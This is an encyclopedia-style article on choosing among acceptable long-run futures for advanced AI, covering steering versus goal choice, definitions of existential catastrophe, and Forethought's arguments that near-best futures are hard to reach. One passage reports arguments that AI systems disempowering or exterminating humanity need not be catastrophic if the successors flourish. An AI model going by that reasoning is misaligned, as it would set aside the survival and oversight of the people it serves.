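# Choosing among acceptable long-run futures for advanced AI

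## Steering an AI and choosing where to steer it

Choosing among long-run futures is a problem in the ethics and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It arises only if AI development goes fairly well, meaning that developers learn to make very powerful systems do what people intend, humanity survives, and neither a rogue AI nor a human tyrant takes permanent control. Very different futures would still be possible. People might stay on Earth or settle other star systems. They might grant rights to digital minds or own them as software. Someone, or some process, would determine which future came about, deliberately or by default, and people disagree about who or what that should be.

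Most technical research deals with an earlier step, usually called "AI alignment", a phrase that people use in two senses. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, gives each sense its own word. *Aimability*, or steering, means making AI systems do what their developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. *Goalcraft*, or choosing the destination, means working out which goals for AI systems would lead to the best outcomes. The post compares them to building a car engine and programming a satellite navigator, since an engineer can design a good engine without knowing where the driver wants to go. It complains that work on steering yields measurable progress and publishable papers, while the choice of destination had no accepted name, so researchers drifted towards steering and left the goals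 to whoever cared to set them.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, makes a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He separates the technical question of how to encode values or principles in artificial agents, so that they reliably act on them, from the normative question of which ones to encode, if any. On the normative question, the minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. The maximalist aim is to align it with the correct or best scheme, across a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel thinks the minimalist aim is a sensible start but may not be enough, since AI systems could be safe and reliable but "still a long way from what ...".

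### Four combinations

Steering an AI can succeed or fail, and so can choosing where to steer it, which gives four possible cases. In *Aligned with Whom* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit give examples of two of them. They use "direct alignment" for a system that pursues its operator's goals and "social alignment" for one that also takes account of everyone it affects.

In the first example, a developer fails to steer an AI towards a good destination. Ted builds software to screen job applications and removes race from the training data because he wants no racial bias. The system's decisions are biased anyway, because it learns from names, addresses and schools, which correlate with race. In the second example, the steering works but the destination is bad. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. It does so, but political polarisation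 rises steeply, and Mark carries on anyway.

Protein structure prediction, one of the established uses of machine learning on Gabriel's list, is a case where both the steering and the choice of where to steer went well. Developers wanted accurate predictions of something useful to know, and they got them. Both would go badly if a ruler ordered software to pick out dissidents and received a program that flagged people more or less at random.

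Better steering makes the choice of destination more important, and that choice determines whether the improvement is welcome. Everyone gains if engineers repair Ted's software, but if they repair the imaginary ruler's software, the ruler finds the dissidents.

### Why the two tasks are entangled

The comparison with engines and navigators implies that people can work on either task while ignoring the other. Gabriel uses the name "simple thesis" for the closely related idea that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets society load whatever values it likes later. Gabriel doubts this because of how the training methods work.

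The method used to train an AI makes some values easier to instil than others. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Act utilitarianism also maximises a total, since it holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. Under a theory of rights, however, a larger total elsewhere does not justify violating a person's right, and an agent that learns by maximising a total may be hard to hold to such a limit. The constrained methods that Gabriel reviewed required engineers to specify every constraint in advance, and even then the agents respected the constraints only approximately. Theories in the tradition of Kant add another difficulty, because an agent must understand what a reason is before it can apply them. This is less of a concern now that language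 models can discuss reasons fluently.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches people and infers what they are trying to achieve, still involves a choice of values because somebody has to pick the people. Gabriel points out that engineers need to know who counts as a moral expert, whose behaviour belongs in the data, and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. A company that trains a system to obey its paying users has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that users' instructions count for more than bystanders' wishes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers still commonly separate the technical and normative sides of alignment. According to the review, this split helps keep a research paper to a manageable size but hides how the two sides affect each other.

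Steering an AI and choosing where to steer it are also connected over time. In April 2024 Katja Grace published a short argument, *The first future and the best future*, on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group. Grace argues that even if AI carried no risk of extinction, great care might still be worth more than speed, because today's systems will shape the next ones, which will shape the ones after that. If the first AI of roughly human ability were a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, Grace would expect quite different events to follow than if it were a system like GPT. People who want to move at full speed are therefore asking for the first future that anyone can reach, when there are many possible futures and others may be much better.

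Grace claims only "a good chance" that the initial direction has lasting effects, which is enough for the argument. But the argument also depends on lock-in, a state in which some feature of society has become very hard to change for a very long time. If later generations could easily change course, taking the first available future would do them little harm.

Many people reply that the choice can wait. In a passage quoted in an AlgorithmWatch position paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI first, then rely on it to solve the other problems. They grant that this makes sense in many cases. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of research on ideal futures, argues that choosing a destination now wouldn't change today's work, which is to solve steering and make sure that well-intentioned people are in command.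 In this plan, those people would then begin a long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible, and the answers would come from that. Someone replies that the questions do matter, but concedes that the work is exploratory and that nobody yet knows how much progress is possible.

Stein-Perlman (2021) gives a fuller reply in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, a post its writer has since marked "no longer endorsed". Stein-Perlman agrees that nobody has to make the final decision as soon as superintelligence exists. The immediate task would be to decide how to decide, and whoever was in control could hand the matter to a well-designed process. But earlier events determine who is in control, which options they regard as legitimate or reckless, and what legal and political constraints apply. A bad "AI constitution",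 written in a hurry before anyone had thought about the long run, could rule out good options later. Stein-Perlman expected these earlier events to settle most of the outcome.

Wanting to wait is a good reason not to draw up a detailed blueprint today, but a weaker reason to ignore the subject, because waiting is also a choice. The plan depends on the people in command wanting a long reflection, recognising a good one, and giving up enough power to let it run, and being able to steer an AI doesn't guarantee any of that.

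### Where catastrophe begins

Discussions of which future to choose usually begin by setting aside catastrophes, typically extinction, takeover by AI with its own goals, and permanent tyranny. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines "surviving" as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. A surviving future is any long-run future without such a loss. An acceptable future is a surviving future that a given moral view would not count as a disaster, so which futures are acceptable depends on the view.

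Existential catastrophe is hard to define. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a story to show that extinction alone is too narrow a test. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage was done when the regime took power, long before the extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk handles this case, because it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that there is a slight chance of escape. Now it seems wrong to say either that humanity's potential has been destroyed or that it hasn't, since potential comes in degrees. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of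 a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, puts the idea more exactly. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value of the future beforehand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The bracket on the right is everything humanity stands to lose, and α is the share of it that an event must destroy in order to count. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α, adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and regards the vagueness as faithful to the concept.

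Takeover by AI is a disputed entry on the list. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if some other kind of being replaces humans, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that disempower or even exterminate humanity, since they might go on to build a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. They might also build something worthless, and the reasoning gives no reason to expect the better result. But it does show that takeover counts as a near-total loss only on certain assumptions about what the AI systems would be like and what they would do.

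Stein-Perlman moves the line the other way, using an imaginary bargain called Earthly Utopia. Human civilisation would last ten billion years on Earth, and almost every life would be better than the best life anyone has lived so far, with great freedom, beauty, learning and joy. In exchange, humanity could never use resources from outside the solar system. Stein-Perlman thinks that today's elites, and almost any other group of people, would accept at once. Yet if an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one, they would be giving up nearly all the value the future could have had. A pleasant future that wastes most of its potential would then be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody living in it had cause to complain.

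That argument depends on the assumption that more wonderful planets make the universe better in proportion to their number, which plenty of people would deny. A commenter on the post also suggested that a civilisation that never expands into space may be unlikely or unstable, since most visions of humanity's future already include such expansion.

Another problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, is that Bostrom's definition compares the future with the most optimistic one within reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to treat this as a missed opportunity, the absence of what they call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises expected value. Greaves's inequality shows the difference. Suppose that Earthly Utopia has 4 per cent of the value of the best future within reach. If people could previously have expected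 5 per cent, the bargain loses a fifth of that expected value, well short of even the 50 per cent standard. If they could have expected 60 per cent, it loses more than nine tenths. So whether the pleasant future is a catastrophe depends on what people could have expected without it.

### Putting a number on a future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) puts such percentages on a scale where extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is a one in ten thousand chance of doing better.

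We can assign a value to any future between extinction, worth 0, and a best feasible future, worth 1, by comparing it with a gamble. A person chooses between having that future for certain and taking a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. They prefer the certain future when *p* is close to 0 and the gamble when *p* is close to 1, so at some point in between they are indifferent. At that point, the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the certain future must also be worth *p*.

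Forethought's example of a guaranteed outcome is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they please. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Someone who prefers this to a 10 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction values it above 0.1. Someone who would still prefer it if the gamble had even odds values it above 0.5. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is "near-best", or a eutopia. Value doesn't jump at either threshold, and moving from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. There is disagreement about how wide a range of futures would be mostly great.

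People who are unsure which moral view is right can average across several. Forethought gives the example of someone who divides their confidence equally among three views. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which places value on sheer scale. The average is about 0.53, so this person should be indifferent between the utopia and a gamble with roughly a 53 per cent chance of the best future. This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Forethought calls that assumption arbitrary and shows that other ways of combining the views can reverse the ranking of the two options.

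The scale works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which excludes views that treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. It can accommodate views on which right and wrong depend on more than consequences, as long as they also rank outcomes. Futures worse than extinction get negative numbers. Greaves notes that some people doubt early extinction would be very bad, which makes it an awkward zero point for them.

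Moorhouse, who co-wrote the essay, warns in a *Better Futures* discussion thread against picturing a future worth 0.00001 as barren or hollow. Our own world might score no higher even with all its harm and pain removed.

### Six views on how to choose

Some people think that preventing catastrophe is enough, and would leave everything else to those who come later. Others argue for a particular account of what is good and want to give it to AI systems as their goal now. Supporters of "viatopia" would first bring society to a safe intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and choose from there. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI would work out what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Pluralists would divide the future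 among different values, so that each community could live by its own and trade with the rest. Gabriel and others who doubt that people will agree on the true morality would look for a fair public procedure that everyone can endorse despite still disagreeing.

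## How many surviving futures come close to the best

The choice among surviving futures matters more when they differ widely in value. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future, if nearly all surviving futures scored above 0.9, even a perfect choice would add less than a tenth of the possible value, and people could reasonably focus on avoiding catastrophe. If a typical surviving future scored 0.01, nearly all of the possible value would still depend on the choice after humanity had avoided every catastrophe.

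Forethought uses "easy eutopia" for the optimistic view that a wide range of futures would be mostly great and that society would probably end up in one of them without aiming for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this view in *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask what share of surviving futures, weighted by probability, would be mostly great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. A moral view is *fussy* if it implies that this share is tiny, say below 1 per cent. The larger the share, the more *easygoing* the view.

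In *Value is Fragile* (2009), a precursor of this argument, Yudkowsky held that human values have many parts and that losing a single one could ruin the future. For instance, a civilisation with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience for ever. Yudkowsky worried about AI that fails to inherit human values, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to futures that people run themselves and enjoy living in.

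### The easygoing liberal

Common-sense utopia is the natural test case. In it, a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it and join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. An easygoing liberal cares mainly that people get to live the lives they want, and doesn't much mind what they choose. On this view, material abundance and personal freedom are more or less enough, so common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

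An easygoing liberal can still think the world is going badly today. Forethought gives the analogy of a person who is happy with work and relationships but has severe chronic pain. Their life is going badly, but curing the pain would bring it close to ideal. Poverty, war and disease are terrible problems that might similarly be curable with the wealth and technology that advanced AI could bring.

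Forethought replies that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments and rigid ranks fixed at birth. These arrangements came from moral beliefs rather than shortages, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. People with very different moral outlooks see something comparable today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. People who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms each year, which may be enough to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

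These critics cannot all be right, but each points to a fault that has persisted despite a vast increase in wealth. That is good evidence that wealth does not correct moral errors by itself. It is weaker evidence about a world after superintelligence, where meat grown without animals might cost less than farmed meat and far fewer people would profit from doing wrong.

### Flaws that contented people could miss

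A society where everyone is rich and gets most of what they want could still be making mistakes. The most obvious possible mistake is staying too small. If additional good lives make the world better, a society that stayed in one solar system would forgo nearly all the value within reach, as in the Earthly Utopia bargain. But hardly anyone would campaign for these extra lives, because people who already exist gain nothing from them.

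Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, offers no safe choice here. Suppose that a fixed stock of resources can support either a thousand lives with a wellbeing of 100 each or a million lives at 5 each. On the total view, which adds up wellbeing, the small population scores 100,000 and the large one 5 million, so a society that chose the small population would get 2 per cent of the value it could have had. A critical-level view subtracts some positive level from each life's wellbeing before adding up the results. If that level is 10, the small population scores 90,000 and the large one minus 5 million, which is worse than an empty world.

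Digital minds raise a similar difficulty, because they could vastly outnumber biological beings. If people owned them like other software, the digital minds might be far worse off than they could have been, even if none of them suffered. Some philosophers would also say that owning a being with moral status is wrong however much it likes its work, or that switching off such a being is a death. But if digital minds had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon hold most of the votes and control most of society. Anyone who thinks distinctively human values matter might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

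People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is the quality of conscious experience. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists say it is getting what you want. The three views support much the same practical advice today, since money, health and education tend to help on every account. Forethought expects this agreement to break down once engineers can design minds. They could build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might think a universe of striving, cultured, affectionate people wastes a tremendous amount of material that could have gone into such machines, while an objective-list theorist could think the machines are the waste. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* guesses that minds like ours would, on careful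 thought, choose a universe full of computers that simulate people, each in a private fantasy realm with perhaps some overlap, though plenty of people would find that future sad.

The first wave of space settlement could decide who controls nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach. Under a first-come, first-served rule, these resources might go to the few people most willing and able to grab them. Equal shares would prevent that, but if people could not easily trade, many shares would go to those who had no use for them or would use them harmfully. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, but someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see that as an almost total waste.

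Forethought lists about ten more possible mistakes. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might fill the universe with identical lives when diversity matters, or tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy when suffering should weigh very heavily. It might also discount the future when it shouldn't. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, it would give up half a billion benefits a thousand years from now to gain one of the same size today.

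No one has to object to everything on this list. A hedonist has no objection to happiness machines, and a critical-level theorist may be glad that the population stayed small. But the examples show that the description of common-sense utopia leaves many questions open, and that on most moral views, at least a few of those questions have wrong answers that would make the future much worse.

### Value as a product of factors

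Forethought suggests that the value of the future often behaves more like a product of several factors than a sum, so failure on one factor can greatly reduce the total. If value were instead the sum of five equal parts, complete failure on one would remove only a fifth of it. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a very diverse world of happy drones because it lacks freedom. Individual lives seem to work similarly. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money, but also severe depression, may have a life much closer to average than to excellent.

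If six factors have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, which sounds like a good future, but their product is only 0.021.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also build a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor has a mean of ½, so the product's mean is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which counts as the best feasible future, scores about 0.48. A mostly-great future must score above half that, or 0.24.

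The share of futures that do so follows from a formula for the product of five such factors:

chance of a value above v = 1 − v × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = −ln v

With v = 0.24, x is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10, which gives a chance of roughly 1.5 per cent. The essay's main definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile. By that stricter standard, the best future scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half that score.

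These numbers depend heavily on how low a factor can go. Suppose wealth and freedom guarantee at least a tolerable result on every dimension, so that no factor falls below one half. Each factor then has a mean of 0.75, and the mean of the product rises to 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The future at the 99.9th percentile also improves, to about 0.71, so the average future has a third of the value of the best one, compared with a fifteenth before. Between 13 and 14 per cent of futures are now mostly great. An easygoing liberal can therefore accept the multiplication and still resist the conclusion by arguing for such a floor. Whether the floor holds depends on whether particular mistakes, such as the wrong treatment of digital minds, would remove nearly all of a future's value or only a large part of it.

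The assumption that the factors are independent matters just as much. At the opposite extreme, all five factors always take the same value, because a wise society gets everything right and a foolish one gets everything wrong. The mean of each factor is still ½, but the mean of the product is 1/6, more than five times its value under independence, and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great. Moorhouse points out in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the expected value of any one of them. Careful reasoning would help with both population ethics and digital minds, so real societies presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes, but nobody knows where.

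The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Such a future could come about if people spread suffering wildlife through the universe, ignored the interests of digital beings or punished wrongdoers without limit. The objection is sound, and letting the factors go negative would not fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. Some bad outcomes have to be subtracted instead, which would make the average future worse. This flaw in the model therefore doesn't support the view that eutopia is easy.

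A different problem arises if there are many more than five factors. With a hundred, the mean of the product is about 10⁻³⁰. The researcher Carl Shulman points out, in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, that if the future is this fragile, efforts to improve it achieve little. Fixing one factor leaves dozens of others wrong, and the future improves from, say, 10⁻¹⁰ of the best to 10⁻⁹. Efforts can gain far more in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. The most valuable task may therefore be to prevent a catastrophe, such as a whimsical permanent dictator, from disrupting that process.

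MacAskill replies that the objection works with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. People could also concentrate on worlds where only one factor is wrong, or look for measures that improve all the factors together. So the choice of destination is most worth working on if value is moderately fragile. If value is very robust, almost any surviving future will be good enough, and if it is extremely fragile, almost any effort will fail.

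### Linear and bounded value

In its second argument, *No Easy Eutopia* classifies moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls, and examines which kinds of view are easygoing. This argument doesn't rely on a list of mistakes.

On a *linear* view, twice the resources can yield twice the value, without limit. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which judges a world by its sum of wellbeing. On such a view, a mostly-great future must use most of the resources within reach. A civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

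Coming close to the best future would also require putting the resources of the other galaxies to almost exactly the right use. Forethought expects the value that different uses get from the same resources to have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which a few uses yield far more than the rest, as with personal wealth or the sizes of cities. Some arrangement of matter would yield the most value per unit of resources, perhaps a planet that lasts for an epoch, or perhaps a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few other arrangements are even half as efficient, a universe of free and happy people could have only a small part of the value it might have had.

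The evidence for the fat tail is suggestive at best. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of harmony that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey measured remembered intensity within ordinary human lives, which is only weak evidence about the upper limits of what any possible mind could feel. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if human brains, which evolved for other purposes, were close to those limits.

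Linear views also require some startling gambles. They prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. About 10²² stars are within reach, so the utopia has at most about 10⁻²² of the possible value, and the gamble is worth around 10¹⁷ times as much. Many philosophers take conclusions like this as a reason to think that value is *bounded*, meaning that there is a ceiling no possible world can exceed. If the ceiling were low enough, a modest civilisation might come close to it, and eutopia would be easy to reach.

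Forethought argues that most ceilings don't have this effect. The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which is far larger than the part we can observe, perhaps infinite, and very probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity contributes only a tiny part of the total, and a curve that levels off slowly is almost straight over such a short stretch. Someone who accepts this ceiling should therefore act almost exactly as if value were linear.

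To avoid that result, the ceiling has to apply to the *difference* that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. But such views awkwardly violate the principle of stochastic dominance. Someone who holds one can prefer option A to option B even though B gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

### One bad star in 10²²

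A view that puts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution may still not be easygoing, because that also depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. For example, we can measure the good in a future by g, the number of star systems as good as common-sense utopia, and the bad by b, the number that are as bad as those are good. If g good systems alone have a value of g/(g + 1), one utopian system scores ½, which is just on the threshold of a mostly-great future, and no number of them can score more than 1.

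One way to include the bad systems is to apply the curve to the goods and the bads *separately* and then subtract, so the future is worth g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1). The other is to treat them *jointly* by applying the curve to the difference, n = g − b, which gives n/(n + 1) when n is positive.

The two methods can rank the same futures in opposite orders. A future with ten good systems and one bad one scores 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, under separate aggregation and 9/10 under joint aggregation. A future with five good systems and no bad ones scores 5/6, or about 0.83, under both. The smaller, flawless future is therefore better under separate aggregation but worse under joint aggregation.

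Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars with flourishing, except for one star system of misery. With separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the one bad system subtracts ½. The total is just under ½, so this future is no better than a single common-sense utopia. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

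The result is more severe if great suffering is worse than great happiness is good, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can get, as Forethought finds plausible. On views that aggregate goods and bads separately, it is easy for a future to contain enough good but almost impossible for it to contain few enough bads, so these views are also fussy, though for a different reason from linear views.

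Joint aggregation is easygoing, since the same civilisation scores almost exactly 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill have two main objections to it. The first concerns a future with a million galaxies of misery, enough happy galaxies to cancel them out exactly, and one star system that is a common-sense utopia. Adding that star system raises the future's value from 0, the same as extinction, to mostly great. They think such a small change in the balance should never make so much difference. The second is that if misery can add up without limit but happiness cannot, even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one, so the view may imply that we should prefer extinction.

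OscarD, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, proposes a version without the tipping problem. Value would be the average welfare of individuals multiplied by a function of their number that levels off, so adding one more happy star system to a great many others would hardly change the result. MacAskill agrees that this avoids the tipping. He says it is related to a theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and still has the other drawbacks: it must apply only to the difference humanity makes, and it would probably favour near-term extinction. OscarD concedes these points and finds total utilitarianism more likely overall.

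Nearly every kind of view in the classification is fussy, but the one easygoing kind could still deserve most of our confidence if the others had worse faults. Linear views do have serious faults, such as implying that we should give up a certain utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance of something better. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse thinks easygoing positions are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless. For example, a person might need only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant, and might expect to secure both through trade.

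### Averaging over moral views

Someone unsure which kind of view is right can try to combine them. The earlier example divided a person's confidence equally among three views and gave common-sense utopia an average value of 0.533. The full example also includes the worst feasible future, whose value differs enormously among the three views, even though extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on all of them.

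| | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Forethought then compares two policies. A safety-focused policy gives a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

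If we treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures and average the columns as they stand, the safety-focused policy is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.533, or about 0.53. Dystopia has an average value of about −3,334, so the upside-focused policy is worth 0.7 − 333, or about −333. This is far worse than certain extinction, almost entirely because of the −10,000 in the last column.

The simple average gives every view the same gap between extinction and the best feasible future. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, MacAskill warns that this looks natural only because of the notation. Views need a common scale before anyone can average them, and there are several ways to build one. Forethought rejects methods that fix the distance between two extreme outcomes, because they depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part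 of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. A person using one of these methods would then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in any choice about outcomes of a known size. The discovery that the universe is big would be an absurd reason to ignore the view that cares about scale.

A more promising method compares the views in pairs. A person who sets no bounds and one who sets only an upper bound agree about misery, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad for both, which requires multiplying the first column by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about how good things can get, so their columns stay as they are. The safety-focused policy now scores about 167 and the riskier, upside-focused policy about 1,667, which reverses the earlier ranking.

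Another method scales the views so that value typically varies by the same amount across possible outcomes on each. Forethought finds that the safer of the two policies then comes out slightly ahead. It tentatively concludes that a person who is unsure which view is right should be fussier than the figure of 0.533 suggests, because on the methods it considers most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for the unbounded view than for the others. Forethought also mentions a possible reply. Before learning what the universe is like, a believer in unbounded value would want the most influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, and so would accept very little influence here.

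The pairwise result is less persuasive than it looks. More than 99 per cent of the safety-focused policy's score of 167 comes from the unbounded column, in which the person had only one-third confidence. Letting a minority opinion decide nearly everything invites the same complaint people make about linear views, that very large numbers outweigh every other consideration. But the simple average has the same defect because of the −10,000 in the other column, and nobody yet seems to have a good way to combine these views.

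### Incomparable futures and unwelcome gambles

All of these calculations assume that a moral view can rank any two prospects. Forethought calls this "a very substantive assumption" and says it needs further work. Consider a universe of blissful machines and a universe of people who love, struggle and discover things. Some people would say that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as slightly more intense bliss, would make it better than the other, but on their view it would not.

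If many futures are incomparable in this way, there may be no fact about what percentage of the best possible value a given future has. The argument for fussiness would still have some force, since a future could be clearly worse than an improved version of itself. But a future incomparable with the best one would not be a definite loss, so anyone who thinks such futures are common has less reason to think that most surviving futures waste most of their potential.

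The conclusion also conflicts with common intuitions about gambles. If eutopia is as hard to reach as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, we should *hope* for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best future. Forethought distinguishes hoping for a gamble from choosing it. A person might think the gamble has greater value and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. This distinction makes the conclusion less alarming in practice, but the intuition is about which prospect is better as well as which one we may choose.

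They try to explain the intuition away by comparing it to the hedonic treadmill, our tendency to believe that one more thing would make life almost perfect, then to raise our expectations once we have it. Common-sense utopia might look nearly perfect to us only because it removes the troubles we know. People who grew up there would see much more room for improvement, or might have altered their own preferences so much that they never noticed what was missing. This is a fair reason to distrust a feeling that utopia is within reach. It is a weaker objection to the judgement that a hundred billion wonderful lives are worth too much to stake on a one-in-ten chance of a better future, because a person can accept that much better futures exist and still hold that their extra value counts only up to a limit.

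### A ceiling that comes from variety

MacAskill has since developed one such limit. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from two imaginary worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and extraordinarily diverse lives. In the other, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Most population theories rank the world of copies higher, since everyone in it is at least as well off. MacAskill thinks this ranking is a mistake and that variety among good lives is valuable in itself.

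On the Saturation View, every possible kind of experience has a place on something like a colour wheel. A good experience lights up its own place and the area nearby, but further similar experiences add less and less light. The value of a world is its total good illumination minus its total bad illumination. In a simplified version with nine cells, copies of a single kind of life can never together be worth more than 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

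On the Saturation View, value has a ceiling because there is only so much variety to realise. This gives a principled answer to an argument for extreme gambles. Suppose we can trade a very good outcome for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much wellbeing, and otherwise nothing. This seems a good trade, but if we keep accepting the same terms, after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². On the Saturation View, tenfold wellbeing would eventually mean little more than extra copies of what already exists in abundance, and it makes sense to stop trading at that point.

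Common-sense utopia might still not be close to the best. In the version MacAskill favours, each experience lights up only a tiny area of the wheel, so a hundred billion contented humans might leave most of it dark. A universe with only one kind of life would too. A near-best future would have to be both large and very varied, which is again a demanding target. Small evils are less of an obstacle, however. Although the view adds up goods and bads separately, a single miserable star system would affect only a small area, so it need not halve the value of the universe.

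A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, on this view, once one kind of bliss has saturated its part of the wheel, it could be better for many people to give up that bliss for lives barely worth living so that one person could have a tiny pleasure of a new kind. MacAskill agrees that the view's consequences in very bad worlds are hard to accept, but thinks that any view that avoids extreme gambles will have similar ones.

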